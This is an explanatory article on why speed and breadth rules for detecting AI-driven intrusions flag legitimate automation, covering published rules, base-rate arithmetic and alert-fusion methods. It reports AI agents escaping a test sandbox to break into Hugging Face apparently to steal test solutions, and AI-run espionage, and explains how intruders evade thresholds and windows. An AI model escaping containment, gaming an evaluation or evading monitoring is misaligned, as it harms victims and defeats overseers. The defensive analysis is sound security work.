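# False positives from legitimate automation when detecting AI-driven intrusions

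## What AI-driven intrusions look like in the logs, and why ordinary automation resembles them

An AI-driven intrusion is unauthorized access to computer systems in which an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and act, chooses and carries out most of the steps. The cases that companies have described publicly since late 2025 involve a great many actions, often against many systems at once, and security teams have responded with detection rules that look for speed and breadth. These rules also raise alerts on legitimate automation, meaning authorized software that acts without a person at each step, because deployment tools, build jobs and a company's own AI agents touch many systems quickly all day. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026. Of those alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8%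 were genuine security risks.

### Telemetry, rules and machine identities

Defenders see an intrusion through telemetry, the records that hosts, networks and cloud services keep of their activity. A server's records list the processes that started, the files they opened and the connections they made. A cloud account's audit log, such as CloudTrail on Amazon's AWS, records requests to the provider with the time, calling identity, source address and operation name. The security software company Elastic advises combining host records with cloud and cluster logs. Host records can show a program collecting credentials, and cloud logs can show someone using them afterwards.

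Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches the processes on a computer and alerts on or blocks suspicious ones. Its alerts go to the security operations center (SOC), the team that investigates them. Most alerts come from detection rules, which are conditions that people write to check the telemetry. Some rules match a single suspicious action, such as copying password hashes from the memory of the Windows logon process, which few employees ever do by accident. Speed and breadth rules instead count what one actor does in a given time. A speed rule fires when the actor performs too many actions, and a breadth rule fires when the actor touches too many different hosts, accounts, services or resources.

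The actor in such a rule is often a machine identity, which is an account, key or token that software uses. A continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) pipeline uses one to build, test and deploy software automatically. Infrastructure automation tools, which create and configure servers from a written description, need one with wide permissions. Robotic process automation (RPA) software logs in to business applications and operates them as an employee would.

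Elastic points out that when an attacker's code runs inside a worker process, its commands may appear in the logs as the activity of a legitimate service account. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* therefore recommends watching for machine identities that behave like a very fast and tireless human. This is sensible advice, but many deployment scripts behave the same way.

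### Three intrusions and their pace

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first case to attract wide attention, an operation detected in mid-September 2025. According to the report, a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Human operators picked the targets and approved the move from one phase to the next, while the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes.

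At the peak, Anthropic recorded thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, and Claude cataloged hundreds of services and endpoints on some targets. Anthropic's accompanying announcement first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected this a day later to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate roughly a thousand times lower. Anthropic counted the requests as the supplier of the model, so a victim's logs would hold only the part of the activity that reached that victim.

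On 28 November 2025, the cloud-security company Sysdig observed an attack inside an AWS customer's account. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) traces the attack to valid credentials that the victim had left in publicly readable storage. The credentials belonged to a user that the victim had probably created to automate AI tasks. Eight minutes after taking them, the intruder had a key to an administrator's account. Over the whole attack, the intruder listed resources in more than ten AWS services and acted through 19 principals, AWS's term for identities that can make requests.

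The figure of 19 counts five users and 14 sessions, but the sessions used only six roles (sets of permissions that a user or program takes on temporarily), so a breadth rule that counted users and roles would reach 11. The intruder also changed its source address with each request, so a count per address would have found almost nothing. The evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial: the speed and style of the code, a link to a nonexistent code repository, and attempts to enter accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012. Sysdig calls the attack AI-assisted, but nobody outside the company knows how many of the decisions a model made.

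The fullest public record of an AI-driven intrusion comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped the environment for an internal test of their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test's solutions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for about four and a half days.

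The recorded activity was slower than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts from 1,130 actions on 13 July to 7,677 on 11 July, and even the busiest day averages only 5.3 a minute. An engineer at a keyboard could match that for a while, but not for four days and nights. Averages hide bursts, and the investigators could count only the actions they recovered. Some of the activity took place on an outside server that the agent used as a base, which Hugging Face's own telemetry did not cover. The intrusion's breadth is easier to see than its speed. By OpenAI's account, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers.

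Most of the agent's actions in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face failed. The company had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agent kept trying new paths, according to the timeline extracts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. An AI system that sorts the company's telemetry first flagged the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

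### Why the resemblance is so close

Speed and breadth became signals partly because the individual steps offered little other evidence. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing tools. The agent at Hugging Face exploited weaknesses that a capable human could have found, and at one point it started Tailscale, ordinary networking software, to help move data out, according to Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), which covers research from around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, similarly reports that AI adds speed and scale without replacing the methods defenders already face.

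Recognizing known malicious files has also become less reliable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Attackers can change a file more easily than they can reach many systems without performing many actions.

Ordinary automation, however, often acts faster and on more machines than the intruders did. Suppose a configuration tool makes ten changes on each of 200 servers in ten minutes. Its 200 actions a minute are more than 70 times the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, and its 200 servers are almost five times as many machines as the 41 workers. An alert threshold low enough to catch the intrusion at its average pace would also flag the tool every time it ran.

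AI-driven intrusions and ordinary automation also share smaller habits. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*) that the agent made every destructive cloud call with the "dry run" option, which simulates a change without making it. Careful engineers build the same option into their deployment scripts. Elastic lists some traits that look more like an AI agent than a human operator, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled move with a malformed command. It recommends using these traits as context for an alert and advises against blocking activity based on them alone. Because they help distinguish an agent from a person, they are of limited use to a company that runs its own agents.

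### How common are machine-speed attacks?

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks the emphasis on machine speed is misplaced. His MalwareTech essay *Machine Speed is a lie* points out that attackers automated most of their work decades ago. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds, and a language model is slow compared with such code. Hutchins argues that vendors now use "machine speed" to describe a very small subset of attacks, namely the stages of espionage and ransomware operations after the first break-in, where human operators still do most of the work.

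Hutchins accepts that those stages are getting faster. The security company CrowdStrike reported that breakout time, the time an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or a higher privilege, averaged 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. But breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared, and Hutchins finds little evidence that AI explains the trend. He says AI-automated attacks are still "extremely rare".

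Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, reports that CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers said the company tracked 26 agentic adversaries in 30 days, with full intrusions taking minutes. CrowdStrike sells defenses against such attackers, and without the total number of adversaries, we can't tell what share were agentic.

Anthropic's September 2026 report finds that the operating model of the 2025 espionage campaign has spread to every class of actor the company investigated. In one case, criminals extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, spanning over 40 corporate customers of a software provider, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic selected the most notable cases for the report and cautions that they are not typical misuse.

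Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, the spread from machine to machine inside a network. This supports Hutchins on frequency, at least up to March 2026. The trend does not support Hutchins, because the share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to analyze, all of them users of one company's models, so the percentages can't be generalized to all attacks.

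Such intrusions seem to be real, spreading and still a small part of the total. Their rarity is a problem for detection teams because the fewer there are, the larger the share of alerts that come from legitimate automation. According to Hutchins, teams that alert on everything are overwhelmed by false positives, and the backlog gives the attacker time to finish. The average breakout time is 29 minutes, so an alert that waits an hour in a queue is often too late to be useful.

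### False positives and benign positives

A false positive is an alert on activity that is not an intrusion. Some false positives come from errors in how a rule interprets telemetry. For example, if a log collector loses its connection for an hour and then delivers the stored records all at once, a rule that measures speed by arrival time will count an hour of normal work as a single burst. Changing the rule to use the time of each event fixes this.

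A benign positive is a false positive in which the rule correctly detected the behavior it was meant to find, but someone had authorized the activity. When the configuration tool changes 200 servers in ten minutes, a breadth rule correctly detects the spread. Raising the threshold above 200 would silence the alert but also hide any intrusion that stayed below the new threshold, including one that reached 41 workers. The rule doesn't need fixing, but the SOC needs to know who owns the tool, how it normally behaves and whether somebody approved this run. The team can then suppress or downgrade the alert for this tool and leave the rule in force for everyone else.

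Analysts who close both kinds of alert as "noise" lose the information they need to choose between the two remedies. They also need to record exactly what was authorized, because approving a program does not mean approving everything it later does. For instance, OpenAI's responders traced a port-sweep alert on 27 June 2026 to an authorized evaluation and let it continue.

### One burst of cloud calls, two readings

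Suppose a machine identity in an AWS account produces the following log entries within eight minutes. The deployment is invented, but the operations come from the Sysdig case, where they involved Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions.

| Entry in the log | As a deployment | As an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| List functions and roles | The pipeline checks what already exists | The intruder looks for a function with a powerful role |
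| Replace one function's code three times | Two versions fail their tests | Each version targets an administrator's account, until one works |
| Raise the function's time limit from 3 to 30 seconds | The new version does more work | The malicious code needs longer to run |
| Create an access key for another user | A scheduled job replaces an old key | The intruder obtains an administrator's key |

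A speed rule would count the same calls whether an intruder or legitimate automation made them. CloudTrail records that someone replaced the function's code but not the code itself, so the entries do not show what the new version does. The account name would not help much either, because the stolen credentials probably belonged to an automation account with permission to update functions. An analyst would have to look first for a pipeline run and an approved code change at that time, and then for a reason for any job to create a key for an administrator.

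## Writing a speed or breadth rule, and what it measures

To write a speed or breadth rule, a detection team decides whose activity to add up, which events to count, over how long, and how many are too many. Sigma (2024) is an open format for detection rules, with a field for each choice. Converters translate its rules into the query languages of different products. Its "event_count" type counts events, which suits a speed rule, and its "value_count" type counts the distinct values in a field, which suits a breadth rule. One example in the specification fires at 100 failed logins to one computer in an hour. Another fires when failed logins between the same two machines involve 100 different user accounts in a day.

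### Actor, event and window

The choice of actor determines which actions a rule counts together. Elastic's *AWS S3 Rapid Bucket Posture API Calls from a Single Principal* (2026) detects someone checking the access settings of many buckets, which are containers for files stored in AWS. It keeps a separate count for each combination of identity and source address. If 50 build machines share one identity and each checks a single bucket from its own address, no count rises above one and the rule avoids a false positive. But the intruder in the Sysdig case changed address with every request, which would have kept the counts just as low.

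Grouping by identity alone has a different gap, because it can count sessions of the same role separately. AWS includes the temporary session's name in the identifier that Elastic's AWS rules use, so the Sysdig intruder's 14 sessions would have produced 14 separate counts, although they used only six roles.

The team also has to decide whether to count failed attempts. Elastic's bucket rule counts only successful requests, so it would miss an intruder who was denied access to most buckets by AWS. This matters for AI agents such as the one at Hugging Face, because most of that agent's actions failed. Elastic's *Kubernetes Multi-Resource Discovery*, a rule for the system Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, also counts refused requests because they show what the caller was trying to reach.

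Fixed time windows can also miss a burst that crosses a boundary. Elastic's AWS rules divide time into ten-second blocks. Suppose a rule fires at six different operations per block, and an intruder performs ten within four seconds, five on each side of a boundary. Neither block contains six, so there is no alert. An eleventh different operation would guarantee one. Sigma warns that fixed boundaries can cause such false negatives. Google Cloud's *Single and multiple event rules in YARA-L* describes a choice between fixed "tumbling" windows and overlapping "hop" windows. Overlapping windows avoid this problem, but a single burst can then reach the threshold in several of them, and someone has to merge the duplicate alerts.

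### Four measures

Most speed and breadth rules use one of four measures. The last column of the table applies them to the configuration tool from the earlier example, which made ten changes on each of 200 servers in ten minutes. It assumes that the tool worked on 20 servers at a time.

| Measure | Definition for one actor, with a window of length W ending at time t | Configuration tool, W = 10 minutes |
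|---|---|---|
| Event count | N = number of the actor's events with t − W < event time ≤ t | 2,000 |
| Distinct targets | D = number of different targets among those N events | 200 |
| Gap between actions | gᵢ = timeᵢ₊₁ − timeᵢ, for consecutive events | 0.3 seconds on average |
| Simultaneous sessions | S(u) = number of the actor's sessions with start ≤ u < end | 20 at any moment u during the run |

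A rule on N, D or S fires when the number reaches a threshold, while a rule on the gap fires when the typical gap falls below a threshold.

The average gap between events adds almost no information beyond the event count, because it is the length of the run divided by that count. The spread of the gaps does add information, because a script that checks a service every five seconds leaves nearly equal gaps, while a person leaves uneven ones.

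Gaps between actions also depend heavily on whether the team measures them per session or per identity. Each of the tool's 20 sessions performs 100 actions in ten minutes, or one every six seconds. A person could manage that pace, but not the average gap of 0.3 seconds across the whole identity. A rule that measures gaps only within each session could therefore miss an AI agent that splits its work among many slow sessions.

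### Published rules and their thresholds

Elastic publishes its rules with the full query and notes on false positives. Its *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* (2024), last updated in November 2026, is meant to detect an intruder exploring a cloud account. Its *Azure Key Vault Excessive Secret or Key Retrieved* covers Microsoft's service for storing passwords and encryption keys. CraftedSignal (2024), a digest of detection rules, gives the threshold for that rule. Splunk, another maker of security software, published an older AWS rule, *AWS Excessive Security Scanning* (Bareiss, 2021), which counts different read-only operations.

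| Rule | What it counts | Per | Window | Fires at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, AWS discovery | Different read-only operations | Identity | 10 seconds | 6 |
| Elastic, S3 buckets | Different buckets | Identity and source address | 10 seconds | 16 |
| Elastic, Azure Key Vault | Retrievals, of at least two kinds | User | 1 minute | About 10 |
| Elastic, Kubernetes discovery | Different kinds of resource | Account, source address and client program | 1 minute | 3 |
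| Splunk, AWS scanning | Different read-only operations | User | None in the query | 51 |

The Key Vault rule is essentially a speed rule, and the bucket rule is a breadth rule. The AWS discovery rule falls between the two, since it measures how many different operations an identity performs in a short time. A script that repeated one operation a thousand times would score one. The rule counts only requests from Amazon's command-line tool, so it would miss an intruder whose Python program called AWS directly.

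Elastic warns that legitimate automation can trigger all four of its rules. For the AWS discovery rule, it lists inventory and compliance tools, deployment pipelines, the infrastructure tool Terraform and security scanners. It labels the rule's noise "medium" and gives it a risk score of 21 out of 100. The bucket rule has the same score, but Elastic labels its noise "high" and its profile "aggressive". For *Azure Key Vault Excessive Secret or Key Retrieved*, Elastic warns of service accounts and scripts that routinely replace old secrets.

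By contrast, Bareiss listed no known false positives for the Splunk rule. That is hard to believe, because the rule has no time window. It counts the different operations a user performs over whatever period the search covers, so a busy administrator could pass 50 in a month without ever working fast. Splunk has since withdrawn *ASL AWS Excessive Security Scanning*, a version of the rule for another log format, saying it "no longer effectively identifies the intended malicious activity".

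Stricter conditions can reduce false positives. Elastic's *GKE Multi-Resource Discovery*, for Google's managed version of Kubernetes, requires five kinds of resource in a minute, where the general rule requires three. They must include some that describe the cluster's layout and some that describe permissions. This rule would not flag an installer that looks up only three kinds of resource during an upgrade, but it would also miss an intruder who looked up only three.

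### From "no person did this" to "this is an intrusion"

The reasoning behind these thresholds is that nobody types six different commands in ten seconds. Elastic writes that such a burst "can indicate scripted reconnaissance". A match is quite good evidence for the "scripted" part, but an earlier version of the rule also counted AWS web console sessions. When an administrator opens a console page, the browser may send a series of read requests at once, and the current version excludes these sessions.

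The word "reconnaissance" needs evidence that the count does not provide. Suppose an alert has two possible explanations, an intruder's script and the company's own script. By Bayes' rule:

odds of an intruder after the alert = odds before the alert × P(alert | intruder's script) ÷ P(alert | company's script)

If both scripts make six different calls within ten seconds every time they run, both probabilities are 1, so the alert doesn't change the odds.

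A speed or breadth rule can be strong evidence on an account that an employee uses only by hand. Normal work there will almost never trigger it, so an alert points to an unexpected program, though that program may be a script the employee has just written. On a pipeline's account, an alert does little more than confirm that the pipeline is running.

### Behavioral twins

Changing the threshold or the window cannot fully solve this problem, and a paper from November 2026 gives a short proof of why. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, wanted to find AI agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. They divide what a detector can observe about a program p into two parts:

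x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The first part, β, describes behavior: which processes start which others, what kind of processes they are, what they do with files, and the number, timing and volume of their connections. The second part, ι, describes identity, meaning any text that names a particular piece of software or service, such as a publisher, a package or a remote server's host name. Two programs a and b are behavioral twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

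Any detector f that uses only behavior receives the same input for both twins, so f(a) = f(b). If a is an AI agent and b is not, the detector must either miss a or falsely flag b. Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial and say that is its point. For example, suppose an agent contacts a language model every few seconds and runs commands in between. Pointing it at a public package index instead produces its twin, an ordinary automation script that behaves in exactly the same way.

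They tested the idea on one Windows 11 laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that were not agents and 9 benign workloads, and ran each one five times. Most of the synthetic agents kept a connection open to a real model provider and sent a harmless command to a shell every five seconds. These agents used an invalid key, so no model answered. Three of the benign workloads ran the same scripts but connected to the Python package index, the npm package registry and Microsoft Graph instead. The others were mainly everyday developer tasks, such as downloading packages and building programs.

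One behavioral rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that had a connection on port 443 (the usual port for encrypted web traffic) and a shell as a child or grandchild process. A broader rule applied the same test to any process. The third detector, Agent Detector, which the authors wrote, also checks whether the remote service is in a catalog of model providers. The table shows the result from most runs with ordinary user rights.

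| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other benign workloads flagged (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Any rule that caught the original agents also had to flag their twins, so those false positives mostly confirm that the twins were built correctly. The other false positive, npm install, is more informative because this command, which developers use to install JavaScript packages, wasn't designed to imitate an agent. On the same laptop, the any-process rule also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop shell.

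Agent Detector's perfect score warrants more caution. Canale and Soulis corrected two of its rules after seeing results from the test, and the tool detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. It also depends on its catalog. In a separate trial, it missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary not in the catalog, while both behavioral rules caught that agent. With so few programs on one machine, the percentages are weak evidence of how these methods would perform across a whole company.

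### Applying the argument to intrusions

Canale and Soulis separate AI agents from other software, not attackers from staff, and every program in their test was harmless. Their two behavioral rules were based on processes and connections rather than speed or breadth. Extending their argument to intrusions is therefore an inference, but a fairly direct one, because their definition of behavior includes the number and timing of a program's actions.

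Suppose a compliance scanner and an intruder's script each read the settings of 30 buckets in ten seconds. The bucket rule fires on both, and raising the threshold to 31 stops both alerts. The rule groups events by identity, but it uses the name only to decide which events to count together, so the result would be the same if the two programs swapped names.

Some published rules already use more than behavior. Elastic's Kubernetes rule excludes several accounts by name, including those of the deployment tool Flux and the security scanner Trivy. Both tools can read many kinds of resources in quick succession, so the rule uses the account name to distinguish them from an intruder who does the same.

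The model provider's name, which worked as an identity in the experiment, would not be enough to show whether anyone authorized a program. It shows that the program is talking to a language model, but an intruder's copy of Claude Code connects to the same provider as an employee's. Canale and Soulis treat authorization as a matter of identity and policy, not behavior. An account name is better evidence of authorization, but an intruder who has stolen a machine identity has the account name too.

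The names of other remote services are only partly useful. Elastic notes that the agent in the Hugging Face attack ran its command channel through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face. A connection to such a site would be unusual for a database server but routine for many developers.

Canale and Soulis point out that the argument applies only to exact twins, and that real agents and real scripts may differ in ways a better behavioral detector could measure. They suggest measuring the pattern in which a language model's answer arrives piece by piece and the delay between the end of an answer and the agent's next command, but they leave testing such features to future work. If the features prove reliable, they could help distinguish an AI agent from a deployment script, even one that runs at the same average speed. They would help much less in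 distinguishing an intruder's agent from the company's own, because both wait for a model before they act.

Counting refused requests might separate intruders from legitimate automation better than counting all requests. A deployment script that has run every day for a year seldom requests things it has no permission to see, whereas the agent at Hugging Face failed constantly. The count still measures behavior, so an intruder that behaved exactly like a legitimate script would evade it too, but that is hard to do without knowing the network.

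### Rules based on a harmful act

A detection team can instead write a rule for an action an intruder needs to take at any speed. Elastic's *Kubernetes Secret Get or List from Node or Pod Service Account* fires when the account of a node (a machine in the cluster) or a pod (a program running there) reads or lists stored secrets, such as passwords and access tokens. The rule has no time window or minimum count, so one request is enough to trigger it. Elastic argues that even a refused request shows intent to reach sensitive material.

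An intruder working steadily at the Hugging Face intrusion's average pace of one action every 22 seconds would never trigger the AWS discovery rule, because six actions would take 110 seconds from first to last and the rule allows only ten seconds. The same intruder's first attempt to read a secret with a pod's account would trigger the Kubernetes rule.

A rule can also combine counting with a harmful act. Elastic's *Kubernetes Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects* fires when one client asks for at least three different secrets. Like the Kubernetes discovery rule, it groups events by account, source address and client program and has a threshold of three. The main difference is that the discovery rule counts kinds of resource instead of secrets. Elastic gives the discovery rule a risk score of 47 and the secrets rule a score of 73. These scores are the company's judgment, not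 a measured rate of true alerts, but they show how much weight it puts on the act compared with the breadth.

For machines that run AI agents, Elastic similarly recommends leaving on rules that detect outcomes, such as collecting credentials or contacting an unusual destination, even when an approved coding assistant started the process. It recommends adjusting noisier rules about routine mechanics, such as repeated package installations on a build machine, according to the machine's role and the program that started the activity.

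Legitimate automation triggers act-based rules too. Elastic's *Kubernetes Secret get or list from Node or Pod Service Account* lists storage drivers, controllers that manage other programs in the cluster, and deployment agents that keep the cluster in sync with a code repository, all of which read secrets as part of their job. A team probably has fewer such programs to identify than programs that make six requests in ten seconds, but the rule covers only the acts somebody thought to include. An intruder who is still listing the account's buckets and roles, and hasn't opened a secret, does not trigger it. At that stage, an unusual number of requests may be the only sign in the logs.

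## Estimating the false alarms before switching a rule on

Before switching on a speed or breadth rule, a detection team can estimate how many alerts it will raise and roughly what share of them will be intrusions. The team can estimate the number of alerts from the company's own logs. The share also depends on how often intrusions happen. Because intrusions are rare, the share is usually tiny, even for a rule that seldom fires on legitimate work.

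### Precision and the base rate

The calculation needs three quantities. The base rate b is the share of all sessions that are intrusions, where a session is one continuous run of activity by one identity. Recall R is the share of intrusions that raise an alert, and the false-positive rate F is the share of legitimate sessions that raise one. Out of N sessions, the rule fires on N × b × R intrusions and on N × (1 − b) × F legitimate sessions. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision:

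precision = b × R ÷ (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to security alerts in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in August 2000.

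Axelsson imagined a small network that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce the precision only to 58%. But if the detector flagged one harmless record in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and its precision would drop to about 2%. At that point, he wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still counts this base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue.

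Two intrusions a day is a high rate, so suppose instead that a company's software runs 20,000 automated sessions a day and an AI agent breaks in once every 100 days, in a single session. A breadth rule fires on 2% of legitimate sessions and has a 90% chance of catching the intrusion. It raises 400 false alerts a day and, on average, 0.009 true ones, so its precision is about 0.002%. Over 100 days, analysts would open 40,000 false alerts for a 90% chance of finding one intrusion. The table shows the effect of lowering the false-positive rate while recall stays the same.

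| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 0.002% | About 44,000 |
| 0.05% | 10 | 0.09% | About 1,100 |
| 0.000045% | 0.009 | 50% | 1 |

Perfect recall would raise the precision in the first row only from 0.00225% to 0.0025%. If intrusions were ten times as common, precision would still be only about 0.02%, and the rule would raise the same 400 false alerts a day. A team can therefore estimate its workload without knowing how often intruders get in.

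The invented numbers are fairly close to those of a real SOC. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) covers network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications from 2018 to 2022. The center recorded 11 successful attacks, about one every 140 days, and between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks.

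Even 0.01% is too favorable, because one noisy attack can set off many alerts. Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts from the last 20 months by cause and traced 1,114 of them to just three successful attacks. One of these attacks, in which the intruder scanned other machines from a hijacked database server, produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts.

### Rates per session, per window and per event

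To estimate a rule's daily false alarms from its false-positive rate, the team needs to know how many decisions the rule makes in a day. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, gives the example of a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. At that frequency, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 29.

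Cloud rules often run far more frequently. A rule that checks 500 identities in ten-second windows, the length Elastic uses in its AWS rules, performs 4.32 million checks a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would raise 2,160 false alerts a day, compared with ten for a rule that checked 20,000 sessions once each. Buyers therefore need to ask what unit a vendor's advertised false-positive rate is measured over, such as sessions or time windows.

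### The alert budget

The alert budget is the number of false positives a SOC has time to investigate each day. Suppose the SOC in the example can spare 100 minutes a day and each alert takes ten minutes. The budget is ten, so the highest tolerable false-positive rate is 10 ÷ 20,000, or 0.05%. If 20 rules share those 100 minutes equally, each can raise at most one false positive every two days, and each rule's rate has to fall to 0.0025%.

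Analysts may also get worse at recognizing attacks when true alerts are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study by Dutt and colleagues in which people judged simulated alerts. One group trained on a set with 52% real attacks and the other on a set with 12%. When both groups then judged a set with 32% real attacks, the group trained on 52% found more of the attacks and mistook fewer false alarms for attacks. The study didn't test a precision as low as 0.09%, so its results don't show how well a SOC's analysts would do at that level.

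At such base rates, almost every rule has a precision close to zero, so precision is a poor way to choose between rules. Recall within an alert budget is more useful. To measure it, a tester sorts the alerts from highest to lowest score, goes down the list until the false positives exceed the budget, and records the share of all attacks found by then.

A detector scores well on this measure when it ranks true alerts near the top. The breadth rule in the example gives every alert the same score. If analysts opened ten of the day's 400 alerts at random, they would have about a 2% chance of finding the intrusion on the day it happened, despite the rule's 90% recall.

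### A simulated company with 26 types of attack

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared detection methods by their recall when allowed at most ten false positives a day. Canale built a simulated company based on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure, with 200 employees, 343 managed devices, 23 services and 166 production machines. Its 35 log sources, which range from laptop processes to database queries, produce 415,040 events a day.

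Canale injected 26 types of attack and labeled every event that was part of an attack. In one type, somebody uses an account in Zurich and then in São Paulo 40 minutes later. In another, a service reads a dataset at 10 to 30 times its usual volume. None of the types is specific to AI agents. He also added and labeled legitimate work that resembles an attack, including incident response, service launches, nightly backups and software the company had never used.

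The main comparison covers ten simulated periods of 36 hours, and the detectors used the first 12 hours of each to learn. The signatures in the table are rules that match one event at a time. The correlation rules also use facts such as who is on call, and some of them are speed rules, such as one that looks for five refused requests in ten minutes. Fusion combines several weak signals about the same person, machine or service into one alert.

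| Method | Attacks found using all alerts | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Correlation rules | 69% | 4,310 | 0% |
| Fusion by adding scores | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR fusion | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 62% | 30 | 49% |

Signatures did best for a SOC with unlimited time. But even a SOC that could investigate 100 false positives a day would have found only 1% of the attacks with them, because their scores did not rank the true alerts above thousands of false ones. The three kinds of fusion found almost the same share of attacks overall and differed mainly in how many false positives they produced.

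### How rarity-weighted fusion works

The method keeps a risk r between 0 and 1 for each person, machine or service. Each new signal has a score s, also between 0 and 1, and comes from a rule that fires f times a day across the company. Canale first reduces the score to a weight w and then updates the risk:

w = s ÷ (1 + f ÷ 10)

new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

The second formula, a noisy-OR, treats the signals as independent chances that something is wrong and calculates the chance that at least one of them is right. The noisy-OR fusion in the table uses the same update but discounts common rules much less, by the logarithm of f.

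The risk halves every six hours. The method sends an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and either at least two different signals contributed or a single signal has a weight of 0.5 or more. It then sends no more alerts about the same person or machine for six hours.

Suppose two rules each fire five times a day with a score of 0.8. Each signal then has a weight of 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or 0.53. If both fire on one account within a minute, the risk rises to 1 − 0.47 × 0.47, or 0.78, and the SOC gets an alert. If the second fires six hours after the first, the earlier risk has fallen to 0.27, so the total reaches only 0.66 and the SOC gets no alert. A slow intruder can therefore escape detection. A longer half-life would keep the earlier risk higher, but when Canale extended it from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

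The breadth rule from the earlier example fires 400 times a day, so the formula reduces a score of 0.8 to a weight of 0.02. Ten such signals would raise the risk only to 0.18. This keeps the deployment tool from flooding the SOC with alerts, but the formula discounts the rule just as heavily when it fires on an intruder.

In one experiment, Canale tested attacks that began with a malicious program new to the company, which a rule for first-seen programs could detect. Fusion found 70% of these attacks when employees installed no other new software, but 5% when the company also installed 300 harmless new programs a day.

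*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of ranking alerts on eight recorded datasets. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Ranking by rarity alone averaged between 0.31 and 0.48, depending on the time window. These averages may understate the value of rarity, because two of the datasets last less than 20 minutes, and in one of these 98% of the alerts came from the attack, so the rare alerts were mostly harmless. On the only dataset from a real company, ranking by rarity over a one-day window scored 0.72.

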